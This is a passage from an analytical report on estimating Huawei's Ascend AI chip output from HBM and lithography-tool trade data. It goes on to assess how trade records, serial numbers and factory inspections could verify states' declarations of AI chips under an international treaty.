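Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative" and treats it as a scenario. One reason for doubt is the assumed price of $15 per GB. At 160 GB per working 910C, 150,000 chips need 24 million GB, which would imply about $450 million of excess revenue once other buyers' 20% is included. But HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters. If the distributors received $45 per GB, the same revenue would represent only 50,000 chips, though a dealer further along the chain could have taken the markup instead. Elsewhere, Epoch AI describes $15 per GB as very conservative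 for estimating the cost of a hypothetical smuggling operation, since a low price keeps that cost down, but here a low price raises the estimated number of chips.

A distributor's normal revenue is also hard to estimate when memory prices are rising. Wang and colleagues report that the average price charged by CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, rose by 63% in the third quarter of 2025 and by 68% in the fourth. If a distributor's prices rose that fast, its revenue would grow to 2.7 times the original level even if it sold the same number of chips, and Epoch AI's method would count the increase as smuggling.

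Even if the extra revenue came from HBM bound for China, some of the sales may have been legal. Patel and colleagues allege that the two companies supplied HBM in packages with non-functional chips, and the controls allow some packaged memory. They also thought that this trade had stopped by September 2025, with revenue back to normal.

### Ascends that don't use HBM

Huawei has worked around the shortage in a way that also makes this method of counting miss chips. The 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 probably use memory closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, which is cheaper and easier to get but slower. The 950PR has as much memory as a 910C but half the bandwidth, so Huawei aims it at the first stage of inference, in which a model processes the user's prompt and needs relatively little memory traffic for each calculation.

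Huawei says the 950PR uses a proprietary HBM called HiBL 1.0, but has not disclosed who makes it or how (TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026)). Epoch AI's main evidence that the memory is not HBM is a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies. Epoch AI also allows that CXMT may have designed a hybrid for Huawei.

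The quantities support the same conclusion as the photograph. At a packaging yield of 80%, making 750,000 chips with 128 GB each would take 120 million GB of memory, or 7.5 million stacks of 16 GB. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 2.8 million stacks left from the stockpile, and Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about 2 million in 2026. Unless those estimates are badly wrong, Huawei can't be building 750,000 950PRs with conventional HBM.

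An analyst could not use LPDDR imports as a substitute, because LPDDR shares a tariff code with phone memory. The 750,000 finished 950PRs contain 96 million GB, as much as 8 million phones with 12 GB each. CXMT also makes plenty of LPDDR in China, so there may be no imports to find.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 shows how little of Huawei's output still depends on foreign HBM:

| Memory | Chips it goes into | Chips in 2026 | Share of units |
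|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign HBM that arrived before 2026 | 910C | 430,000 | 29% |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 5% |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 16% |
| Other memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 50% |

Even a perfect record of all HBM entering China in 2026, legally or not, would account for about one in twenty Ascend chips. Adding the HBM stockpiled from earlier imports raises the foreign share to 34% of units and about 43% of computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. The share of computing power is higher because the 910C, which uses the stockpiled HBM, is the faster chip by Epoch AI's measure. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out by the end of 2026, and most of the foreign share will then disappear.

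### Chinese HBM

CXMT is moving more of its production to HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate its capacity in wafers per month:

| End of year | Wafers for HBM | All DRAM wafers | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

These are estimates because CXMT discloses almost nothing about HBM. It doesn't mention the product in its share prospectus, and ordinary memory brought in about 99% of its revenue in 2025. The allocation could also change quickly. CXMT earns more from ordinary DRAM, which gives it a reason to shift to HBM slowly, but the Chinese government wants more HBM. According to a Korean press report relayed in Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, CXMT is converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM. At its expected capacity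 for the end of 2026, that would be 70,000 wafers a month, more than double the estimate in the table.

The number of wafers CXMT processes doesn't translate directly into a number of stacks, because much of the output is lost to defects. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of it survives die production and 70% of that survives stacking, for an overall yield of about 25%. If the yield doubled to 50% by the end of 2028 while production rose from 30,000 to 100,000 wafers a month, the output of working stacks would grow 6.7 times, compared with 3.3 times from the extra wafers alone. An analyst therefore needs both the wafer count and the yield, but CXMT doesn't publish either.

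A second Chinese company, XMC, is starting to make HBM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as companies such as Cambricon and Alibaba compete for it. On those assumptions, Huawei could make around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 without importing HBM.

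Recent news suggests that the increase is late. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that by August 2026 CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, which is more advanced than its earlier HBM3. On 28 October Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests CXMT's chips performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E.

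Reports disagree on whether and when CXMT will mass-produce HBM3. Newsquawk reported that mass production would begin in 2026, while industry sources in Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* said the product was still in testing and unlikely to be ready within the year. Wang and colleagues think CXMT may skip HBM3 and go straight to HBM3E.

Whether CXMT was already making usable HBM3 in the first half of 2026 affects that year's count, because the 950DT needs memory of at least HBM3 quality. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and a finished Ascend, so wafers that CXMT started in November 2026 would become chips around April 2027. If CXMT was not making usable HBM3 by mid-2026, most of the 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects from Chinese memory belong in the 2027 count.

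## Counting chipmaking tools instead

Whether CXMT and SMIC can supply enough memory and logic dies depends on their machines, and many of the most important ones still come from abroad. The US House Select Committee on the CCP estimates that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on machines and services from the big foreign toolmakers, including ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron.

In some ways these tools are easier to track than chips. The most important ones cost tens of millions of dollars each, China buys perhaps a hundred of them a year, and they run for many years. Some have only one supplier. But a lithography machine can help make millions of chips of any kind, while an HBM stack goes into one chip, so estimating accelerator production from tools takes much more guesswork than estimating it from HBM.

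### Heading 8486

Most chipmaking tools fall under HS heading 8486, which has five six-digit codes:

- 8486.10 covers machines for making silicon ingots and wafers.
- 8486.20 covers machines that turn wafers into chips, including lithography, etching and deposition equipment.
- 8486.30 covers machines for making flat-panel displays.
- 8486.40 covers machines for making masks, assembling chips and handling wafers.
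- 8486.90 covers parts and accessories.

The legal notes give this heading priority over other machinery headings, so officials have less room to disagree over how to classify a chipmaking tool than over how to classify an accelerator board. But the heading leaves out optical tools for inspecting wafers, which fall under 9031.41 with the measuring instruments.

An analyst interested in accelerators would start with code 8486.20 and use 8486.40 for packaging. Total trade under 8486.20 is weak evidence of AI chip production, because an etching machine for car chips has the same code as one for Ascend AI chips. Lithography machines are the most informative items under that code.

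### Lithography machines in the customs data

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019. SMIC instead uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which shine light of a longer wavelength through a thin layer of water. SMIC exposes each of the finest layers several times, a technique called multipatterning.

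Chinese customs reports a unit count for lithography machines. Evertiq reported that China imported 16 of them from the Netherlands in one month, apparently November 2023, for $762.7 million, or about $48 million per machine. The total value was ten times that of a year earlier.

The 16 machines probably included some cheaper, older types, because their average price was below that of an immersion machine. An immersion machine costs close to $90 million according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, while another estimate, discussed below, implies about €65 million. If the cheaper machines cost $15 million each and the immersion machines cost $70 million to $90 million, between seven and ten of the 16 were immersion machines. Working this out requires both the total value and the unit count. An analyst with only the unit count would probably have assumed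 that all 16 could make advanced chips.

Monthly figures jump around because each machine is so expensive, so it is better to add up a full year. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* (2023), said that China's purchases could move the figures for all Dutch exports to China.

The importing province can help show what a machine makes. CXMT's main plant is in Hefei, in Anhui province, so a lithography machine imported into Anhui probably makes memory. Imports into Beijing are harder to interpret. SMIC is expanding its 7 nm and 14 nm plants there, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, but CXMT is expanding there too. Chinese customs also assigns imports to the province where the importer is registered, which may not be where the machine is used.

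The best recent count comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, which estimates that China has received 343 immersion machines since 2012, according to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026). About 270 are one model, ASML's NXT:1980i. China bought 179 of those in 2024 and 2025 for more than €11.6 billion, or about €65 million each. ASML's published accounts are not detailed enough to confirm these numbers, and nobody outside China seems to know how many of the machines still run.

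The CTS count of 90 for 2024 does match a separate calculation. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) multiplies the 129 immersion machines that ASML shipped worldwide that year by China's 70% share of sales, which gives about 90.

EUV machines are so rare that a single one matters. *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China* (Chen, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that US officials confronted ASML with concerns that one might have reached China. Customs totals probably couldn't settle this, since a smuggler could ship the machine in pieces under other tariff codes. ASML's records of where each machine went would be a better source.

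### From scanners to wafers

The American Enterprise Institute also estimates what the 90 machines could do. An NXT:1980i can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, so one running nonstop would make about 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year, and 90 would make about 217 million.

The number of wafers depends on how many of those passes each wafer needs. A 7 nm chip goes through about 80 lithography steps, and a dozen or so of the most critical layers need two to four exposures each. A wafer would need 24 to 48 passes if only those dozen layers used immersion machines, and 92 to 116 if every step did. The 90 machines could print from 1.9 million to 9 million wafers a year. The American Enterprise Institute's own estimate is "several million".

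That is far more than SMIC's advanced lines can process. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, or 720,000 a year at the higher rate. If each machine achieves 60% of its theoretical maximum, SMIC would need 12 to 58 of the 343 immersion machines China has received to run all its advanced lines. Most of the others must be making memory or older kinds of logic, sitting in storage, or no longer running.

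An analyst can't work out China's output of advanced chips by multiplying the number of lithography machines by their speed. An estimate of SMIC's capacity is a better starting point, although it is harder to check against trade data.

### From wafers to Ascends

A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a 300 mm wafer:

*dies per wafer ≈ (π × 150² ÷ A) − (π × 300 ÷ √(2A))*

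*A* is the area of one die in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second removes the incomplete dies around the edge. For the Ascend 950's dies of about 400 mm², the calculation is:

1. 177 − 33 = about 143 dies per wafer.
2. If half of them work, that leaves about 71.
3. Each Ascend 950 needs two, so one wafer is enough for about 35 chips.
4. Making 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, takes about 42,000 wafers.
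5. 42,000 ÷ 720,000 = about 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity.

Several corrections raise that share. About 430,000 of the forecast chips are 910Cs, each of which uses two dies of around 665 mm². Only about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer. If defects occur at random, a process that yields 50% at 400 mm² yields about 32% at 665 mm², so a wafer produces enough good dies for about 13 chips. The forecast then requires about 64,000 wafers, or 9% of capacity. If one package in five fails during assembly, it requires 80,000 wafers. And if SMIC's capacity rose steadily from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month during the year, it processed 630,000 wafers, and the share rises to about 13%.

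In the other direction, some of the 910Cs probably use dies that Huawei stockpiled from TSMC, and these need no SMIC wafers at all.

Neither the yield nor the share of wafers that SMIC gives to Ascends is public. The table shows how many Ascend 950s SMIC could supply dies for in a year at 60,000 wafers a month, before packaging losses:

| Die yield | 5% of wafers go to Ascends | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
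| 20% | 0.5 million | 1.0 million | 3.1 million |
| 50% | 1.3 million | 2.6 million | 7.7 million |
| 70% | 1.8 million | 3.6 million | 10.8 million |

The highest number is 21 times the lowest, and none of these assumptions is absurd. The American Enterprise Institute reports that yields on SMIC's 5 nm process may be as low as 20%, and SMIC's older 7 nm process should have higher yields. Patel and colleagues say Ascend chips use a fairly small share of SMIC's advanced capacity because the smaller processors in phones make better business sense.

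That share could change quickly. If SMIC moved another 6% of its wafers from phone chips to Ascends, it could make roughly twice as many Ascend dies without importing any new machines. Patel and colleagues point out that other Chinese phone companies can still get their processors from TSMC, so Huawei could make fewer of its own without leaving China short of phones.

The real upper limit is also higher than an estimate based on SMIC's capacity alone, because SMIC is not the only possible supplier. Huawei is equipping its own factories, and Patel and colleagues cite reports that these factories' combined production could exceed SMIC's in 2026. The House Select Committee on the CCP says another company, Huali, is preparing a 7 nm line in Shanghai.

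Tool data are therefore good for ruling out extreme claims. An analyst could use them to reject a claim that Huawei would make 100 million Ascends in 2026, because there wouldn't be enough wafers. But the analyst couldn't use them to determine whether Huawei made 800,000 or 3 million.

### Stored, upgraded and Chinese-made tools

A machine's import date can be a poor guide to when it starts making chips. Chinese companies had a strong reason to buy early, because ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:1980i since September 2024. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to a Financial Times report relayed in 自由時報's *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026). If they put a third of these machines into use each year, their capacity will keep growing for three years even without further imports.

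The importer's name can mislead too. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two neighbouring factory buildings joined by a bridge that carries wafers. One makes advanced chips and is on the US trade blacklist, while the other officially runs older processes and can import tools freely. A tool accurately declared as going to the second building could therefore help production in the first. Checking in person is difficult because American officials need Chinese permission for each visit, which can take months, and Chinese security staff escort them.

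Owners can also increase the output of machines they already have. Chinese factories have upgraded older ASML machines with parts from the secondary market and help from outside engineers, according to a Financial Times report cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The American Enterprise Institute gives a range of 275 to 330 wafers an hour for this class of machine. If upgrades moved all 270 NXT:1980is from the lowest rate to the highest, China would gain the equivalent of 54 more machines running at the lowest rate, but the unit count in the customs data would not change.

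Parts for chipmaking machines might appear under customs code 8486.90. But in *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm*, Martindale quotes Judith Huismans of RAND Europe as saying that the Dutch government has no control over their export. Without licence records, an analyst has only the customs totals, and a rise in them could mean repairs, upgrades or stockpiling. A sharp fall might be more informative, because the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. If parts and engineers stopped arriving, some machines would probably slow down or stop, unless Chinese suppliers filled the gap.

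Second-hand machines create a different problem. If a Korean factory sells a used ASML machine to a Chinese one, Dutch export data won't include the sale. Chinese customs should still record the machine as Dutch in origin, but its declared value may be a fraction of the price of a new one. An analyst who divided total import value by the price of a new machine would therefore count too few, so the unit column is much better than the value for counting used machines.

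Then there are tools that never cross a border. Naura, which makes etching and deposition equipment among other things, was the world's fifth-largest toolmaker by sales in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. AMEC also makes etching tools, and its revenue grew by more than 30% that year. SiCarrier, a company widely linked to Huawei, showed around 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025. Chinese suppliers' share of purchases by Chinese factories rose from about 10% to 35% in three years, but it varies by type of tool:

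| Type of tool | Chinese suppliers' share in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | Over 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |

These shares make the total value of imports under 8486 hard to interpret. Suppose Chinese factories spend $10 billion on tools in each of two years, and the domestic share rises from 10% to 35%. Imports fall from $9 billion to $6.5 billion, a drop of 28%, even though the factories spent the same amount. New factory capacity must now get at least half its equipment from Chinese suppliers, which would bring imports in this example down to $5 billion or less.

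### Checking against suppliers' accounts

Because ASML supplies nearly all the world's immersion machines, its accounts are a useful check on customs figures. In 2023, Chinese customs data gave an early sign that ASML's sales forecast for China was too low. The consultancy JW Insights found in the data that imports of Dutch lithography machines had reached $2.58 billion by July, more than the $2.36 billion ASML had expected to sell in China all year. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese firms were rushing to stockpile machines before new Dutch rules took effect that September.

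China's share of a toolmaker's sales can fall much faster than the value of those sales. Its share of ASML's sales is heading for about 20% in 2026, down from more than a third in 2024, but ASML's total sales have grown a lot over that time. In July, ASML forecast total sales of €43 billion to €45 billion for 2026, and a fifth of that is about €9 billion. Its sales to China in 2024 were nearly $12 billion, or around €11 billion, so the fall in value would be only about a fifth.

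ASML's finance chief expected the additional Chinese demand to come mainly from domestic makers of logic chips, according to *ASML预计2026年中国市场净销售额占比约20%* (宁, 2026). Customs data can't separate purchases by logic chipmakers from those by memory chipmakers, except perhaps by province.

Besi's sales to China would be a closer check on the last stage of production, because the Dutch company's machines attach dies inside chip packages. But those machines package many kinds of chips, and China's share of Besi's sales could rise simply because customers elsewhere bought less.

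A government can get much better data than the public can. For *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP examined toolmakers' own sales figures by type of Chinese customer. It found that toolmakers outside the United States sold slightly less to restricted Chinese companies in early 2025 than in 2024. Such figures can show which company bought a tool, but not where the tool went after delivery.

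### Tools or memory?

Imports of chipmaking tools are an earlier sign of chip production than imports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A factory has to install and test a machine before producing anything with it, and stockpiled machines may sit unused for years. HBM can go into a chip package as soon as it arrives, although Huawei's stockpile lasted about two years.

HBM gives a narrower estimate than SMIC's capacity because each chip needs a fixed number of stacks and HBM has few uses outside accelerators. Under the assumptions used earlier, Huawei's share of the 2024 stockpile was enough for 0.9 million to 1.04 million 910Cs in total, while SMIC's capacity is compatible with 0.5 million to 10.8 million Ascends in a single year. But the HBM estimate leaves out chips with Chinese HBM or other memory, which make up about two thirds of Epoch AI's forecast for 2026.

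Tool data should also stay useful for longer than HBM data. Imported HBM will account for very little of Huawei's production once the stockpile runs out, but Chinese lithography is much further behind than Chinese HBM. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* describes the new machines as in mass production, but Tom's Hardware puts planned output at about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with roughly 130 a year from ASML. The bank UBS expects high-volume production in two to five years, according to TNW. Until then, nearly every new immersion machine in China will be imported.

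New export controls could cut that period short. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) reports that Washington was preparing to press the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling or servicing nearly all DUV lithography machines in China. Under such a ban, legal imports would nearly disappear, but the machines already in China could keep working for as long as their owners could maintain them.

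For the next few years, the most useful tools to track may be the ones that make memory. SMIC seems to have far more logic capacity than Huawei's Ascends need, so another 50 lithography machines at SMIC might not lead to any more accelerators, while more HBM probably would. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT can still buy leading equipment from Japanese suppliers for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between the dies in an HBM stack. A rise in Japan's exports of this equipment to Anhui, where CXMT has its main plant, could give a year or more of warning that Chinese HBM production will grow. But the tariff code also covers tools for ordinary memory, so the analyst would need the suppliers' sales records to be sure the tools were for HBM.

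## Using trade records to check a treaty declaration

Under a treaty, each government would declare how many accelerators it has, so the treaty body would only have to check that number, whereas an analyst counting from outside has to estimate it from scratch.

The most detailed plan for such a declaration comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have each government list every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days. The list would give the chips' location, type and quantity, and their serial numbers where available. Governments would update it at least every 90 days.

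### Minimums, contradictions and totals

Trade records can set a minimum for the number of chips a state should account for. If manufacturers' records show that 300,000 accelerators went to a country, and its export records show that 10,000 left, its government should be able to account for the other 290,000. A declaration of 200,000 would need explaining. This calculation requires sales records or shipment-level records that name the product. Published totals give a much weaker minimum. In the earlier example of $500 million of H100 servers, the minimum was 9,600 chips, while the central estimate was 14,300.

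Trade records can also contradict a state's declaration even when nobody knows its total number of chips. Nvidia's files might show that a chip with a certain serial number went to a data centre in Jakarta, while Indonesia's register doesn't list it. Inspectors need records they can match item by item, so serial numbers are best and individual customs declarations are second best. Comparing one country's published export totals with another's import totals, known as a mirror comparison, can suggest where to look but can't identify a particular chip.

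Trade records are hardest to use for estimating a state's total number of chips. The resulting range is wide enough for a government to hide many chips. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and by their figures 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach that limit in less than 12 days. No estimate of China's total comes close to being precise to within 1,000 H100-equivalents.

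### A false declaration

Suppose a country has 600,000 accelerators. It imported 300,000 openly, got 40,000 from smugglers and made 260,000 itself. Its government declares 440,000, of which 280,000 are imported and 160,000 domestic, and hides the other 160,000.

| Hidden chips | Number | Using published trade totals | Using sales records with serial numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported openly | 20,000 | Missed | Caught |
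| Smuggled | 40,000 | Missed | Known to be missing, but not where they went |
| Made at home | 100,000 | Missed | Missed |

Published trade totals would not reveal even the undeclared chips that were imported openly. At $34,000 per chip, 300,000 chips would appear as $10.2 billion of servers. With the same uncertainty as in the earlier example, an analyst would convert that value into an estimate of about 227,000 to 401,000 chips, and the declared 280,000 is well within that range.

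With serial numbers, inspectors could catch the missing imports without checking them all. One in 15 of the openly imported chips is absent from the register, so the chance of finding a gap in a random sample of *n* chips is

*1 − (14/15)ⁿ*

A sample of 45 gives inspectors a 95% chance of catching at least one undeclared chip. If the government had hidden only 500 of the 300,000 chips, they would need to check about 1,800 for the same chance. The sample has to come from the sellers' records, because a sample from the government's own register would show whether the declared chips exist but would never include one the government had left out. Inspectors would also have to visit some of the chips, since a government could list a serial number and keep the chip somewhere else.

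The smuggled chips would probably show up as a shortfall in another country. If the sellers had delivered them to a dealer in Malaysia, and Malaysia had joined the treaty, its register would be 40,000 chips short. Inspectors would then know that chips were missing, but would need other evidence to find them.

Customs records would not include the 100,000 domestic chips because they never crossed a border, and the only sales records belong to a company that the government may control. Memory imports might point to undeclared chips if they exceeded what the declared chips used. But the government could say that the extra memory was in a warehouse or had failed during packaging.

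### What the verification proposals ask for

In Wasil and colleagues' scheme, customs analysis does not need the suspected country's permission, unlike inspections of chip factories. Their precedent for using customs data is Blue Lantern, a State Department programme that checks arms sales before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Blue Lantern is a good model for following up a suspicious sale, but it involves more than customs analysis. Checking how a buyer uses the goods usually means contacting or visiting the buyer, which the buyer's government could obstruct.

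In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues are more cautious about what a country can learn alone. They think unilateral methods can show in broad terms how another country is investing in computing and power, but are of limited use for finding out what its chips are doing. They also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors can't ignore small sites, and modest errors in a national count matter more.

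*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. A government that had the chips could probably hide a site with 5,000 H100s. Such a site needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide already exceed 10 megawatts.

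Scher and colleagues' later draft relies heavily on sales records. It calls for collecting several years of records from chip designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. A country's own authorities would see all the records, while international inspectors would spot-check samples. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

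A seller's records are persuasive evidence when the seller is a foreign company with no reason to protect the buyer. Huawei's records are much less persuasive, because the Chinese government could ask the company to keep a second set of books. A random sample from the incomplete set would not reveal the missing sales.

The draft also seems too optimistic about small clusters. It rates supply-chain tracking as very useful to international inspectors for clusters of every size down to 16 H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful to a country's own authorities for clusters of 100 or fewer. It is hard to see why inspectors working from samples would do better than a government with complete files.

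### One supply chain or two?

Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring chip production is feasible because few companies are involved. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips use versions of one TSMC process that probably runs in only two or three plants. They say the production of HBM and of EUV lithography machines is similarly concentrated. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips, and think that tracking critical equipment could probably prevent covert production for years.

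This argument is strong for most of the world. Huawei's chip output, measured in computing power, is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, so inspectors at TSMC and a few packaging plants could count most new AI computing capacity.

But a treaty between the United States and China has to cover China's own production, and most of those bottlenecks don't apply there. Scher and colleagues suggest recognising AI chips partly by their large amount of HBM, but half of the Ascend chips in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 probably contain none, so an inspector who relied on that sign could miss them.

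Scher and colleagues mention China's "emerging domestic supply chain", but say monitoring still seems quite feasible. A version of the argument on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* omits this caveat. The caveat deserves more weight than either version gives it, because one per cent of Huawei's forecast output for 2026 is 8,800 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the draft's training limit in a little over a day.

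### Nuclear export reports

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses trade reports to check national declarations. It inspects civilian nuclear programmes to make sure that nobody diverts material to weapons. According to the IAEA's guidelines, its board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, an agreement under which countries give the agency more information and access.

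Countries that accept the Additional Protocol report their exports of listed nuclear equipment and materials. The version for EU countries, *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria*, requires them to state what the goods are, the quantity, and where the buyer intends to use them. Customs declarations for AI servers often omit the intended place of use. The American forms, *AP-A through AP-Q various site forms*, include one for exports and another for confirming imports, so the IAEA can compare the two. They also include a list of nuclear-related manufacturing activities, because countries must declare domestic production of certain equipment.

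Nuclear inspectors can request access to resolve an inconsistency in the information they have, with at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site (US Department of Energy, 2021). An AI treaty could use trade records in the same way, so that a missing serial number would justify a visit even if it didn't prove a violation.

The nuclear reporting timetable would be too slow for chips. Exporting governments have 60 days after the end of each quarter to report to the IAEA, so it might not learn of a shipment on 2 January until 30 May. A large cluster could finish many prohibited training runs by then. Scher and colleagues would require at least 14 days' notice before any transfer, plus approval from the treaty's technical body.

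### Mismatched chemical declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention better shows how often two honest governments disagree. It sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while industry often produces Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

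Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each government declares how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it traded with each partner during the year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then compares the two partners' declarations. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes two kinds of discrepancy. In one, a government declares an export above the reporting threshold and its partner declares no import. In the other, both declare the trade but their figures differ by more than the threshold.

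| Year of trade | Transfers above the threshold | With a discrepancy | Share | Countries involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

The figures for 2023 come from OPCW (2025) and those for 2019 from the Stimson Center. According to OPCW (2017), member states asked for "additional focused attention" to the problem in December 2016, nearly two decades after the convention took effect in 1997, and it has still not been solved.

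The mismatches come partly from how governments add up the data. The declarations are national totals for each chemical (OPCW, 2022). If one company forgets to report a shipment, the national total is wrong, and there is no way to tell from the total which company it was. The two governments can also count a shipment in different years if it leaves in December and arrives in January. Governments also report in different ways, and the WTO describes guidance meant to harmonise their practices and reduce the mismatches.

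Other results in the 2025 report also suggest carelessness more than cheating. Only 76 of 102 governments submitted their annual declarations on time. Inspectors visited 200 industrial sites in 2024 and asked for 108 of the sites' declarations to include more information, but recorded no "uncertainties" about compliance. Three other visits were unnecessary because errors in the declarations had made the sites look subject to inspection.

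For Schedule 1 chemicals, by contrast, both governments had notified the OPCW of and declared 28 of the 29 transfers declared for 2023. Both governments must report each shipment in advance, so a shipment can't get lost in an annual total.

The difference affects how much a mismatch can reveal about cheating. Suppose every dishonest transfer produces a mismatch, and nearly all the observed mismatches are honest mistakes. Then a mismatch multiplies the odds of cheating by

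*1 ÷ (share of honest transfers that don't match)*

For Schedules 2 and 3, a mismatch multiplies the odds of cheating by 1 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4. For Schedule 1, it multiplies them by 1 ÷ (1/29), or 29. If inspectors had thought there was a 1% chance of cheating, a mismatch would raise it to about 1.4% under Schedules 2 and 3 and 23% under Schedule 1. The Schedule 1 sample is small, but the gap is so wide that a chip treaty should copy the Schedule 1 system and have both governments report each shipment.

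Nvidia is expected to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026. If they all travelled in racks of 72, there would be about 82,000 racks to record, which a digital register could handle. Smaller shipments would add to that number.

### Counting chips at the factory

Shipment reports will not cover a chip that goes from a Chinese packaging plant to a Chinese data centre unless the treaty also requires reports on domestic transfers. Scher and Thiergart suggest registering the important factories, inspecting them, and having firms document each transfer and storage of components. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring memory and logic production, testing, packaging and assembly.

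| Record or check | What inspectors learn | What the inspected country has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Factory declarations | How many wafers and good dies each plant produces | Disclosure of output and yields, which companies usually keep secret |
| Inspections of chip factories | Whether those declarations are true | Foreign inspectors, cameras, stock audits and interviews with staff |
| Inspections of packaging plants | The number of finished accelerators and their serial numbers | Access to every plant that can package them, and to its deliveries of dies and memory |
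| Chain-of-custody records | Where each chip went after packaging | Access to sales and storage records, including those of military customers |

Declarations alone would be easy to falsify. At a yield of 50%, 42,000 wafers provide enough dies for about 1.5 million Ascend 950s, before packaging losses. If the factory reported a yield of 40%, its records would show enough dies for only 1.2 million. It could send the dies for the other 300,000 chips to a secret packaging line, and its declared wafer count would still be correct.

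Inspectors would therefore have to watch the factory test its dies, or do their own tests on samples of the rejected ones. Scher and colleagues would treat broken AI chips as working until someone certifies that they have been destroyed. Applying that rule to rejected dies would stop a factory from hiding good ones in the scrap.

Packaging plants are probably the best place to count. Each accelerator becomes a finished product there, and inspectors can check the number of dies that arrive, which should equal the number in finished chips plus those rejected or still in storage. An accelerator can also get its serial number before it leaves the plant.

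Monitoring factory exits would be less useful for chips than it was for missiles, because a suitcase can hold dozens of packaged chips. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed American and Soviet inspectors to monitor the exits of certain missile plants and to weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a relevant missile.

None of this helps with a factory the government hasn't declared. Scher and colleagues' draft would stop production wherever monitoring isn't feasible, but that rule can't be enforced at a plant nobody knows about. The plant would have to be found through intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and toolmakers' records. Scher and Thiergart warn that new ways of making chips could weaken supply-chain tracking, particularly if highly capable AI helps to develop them.

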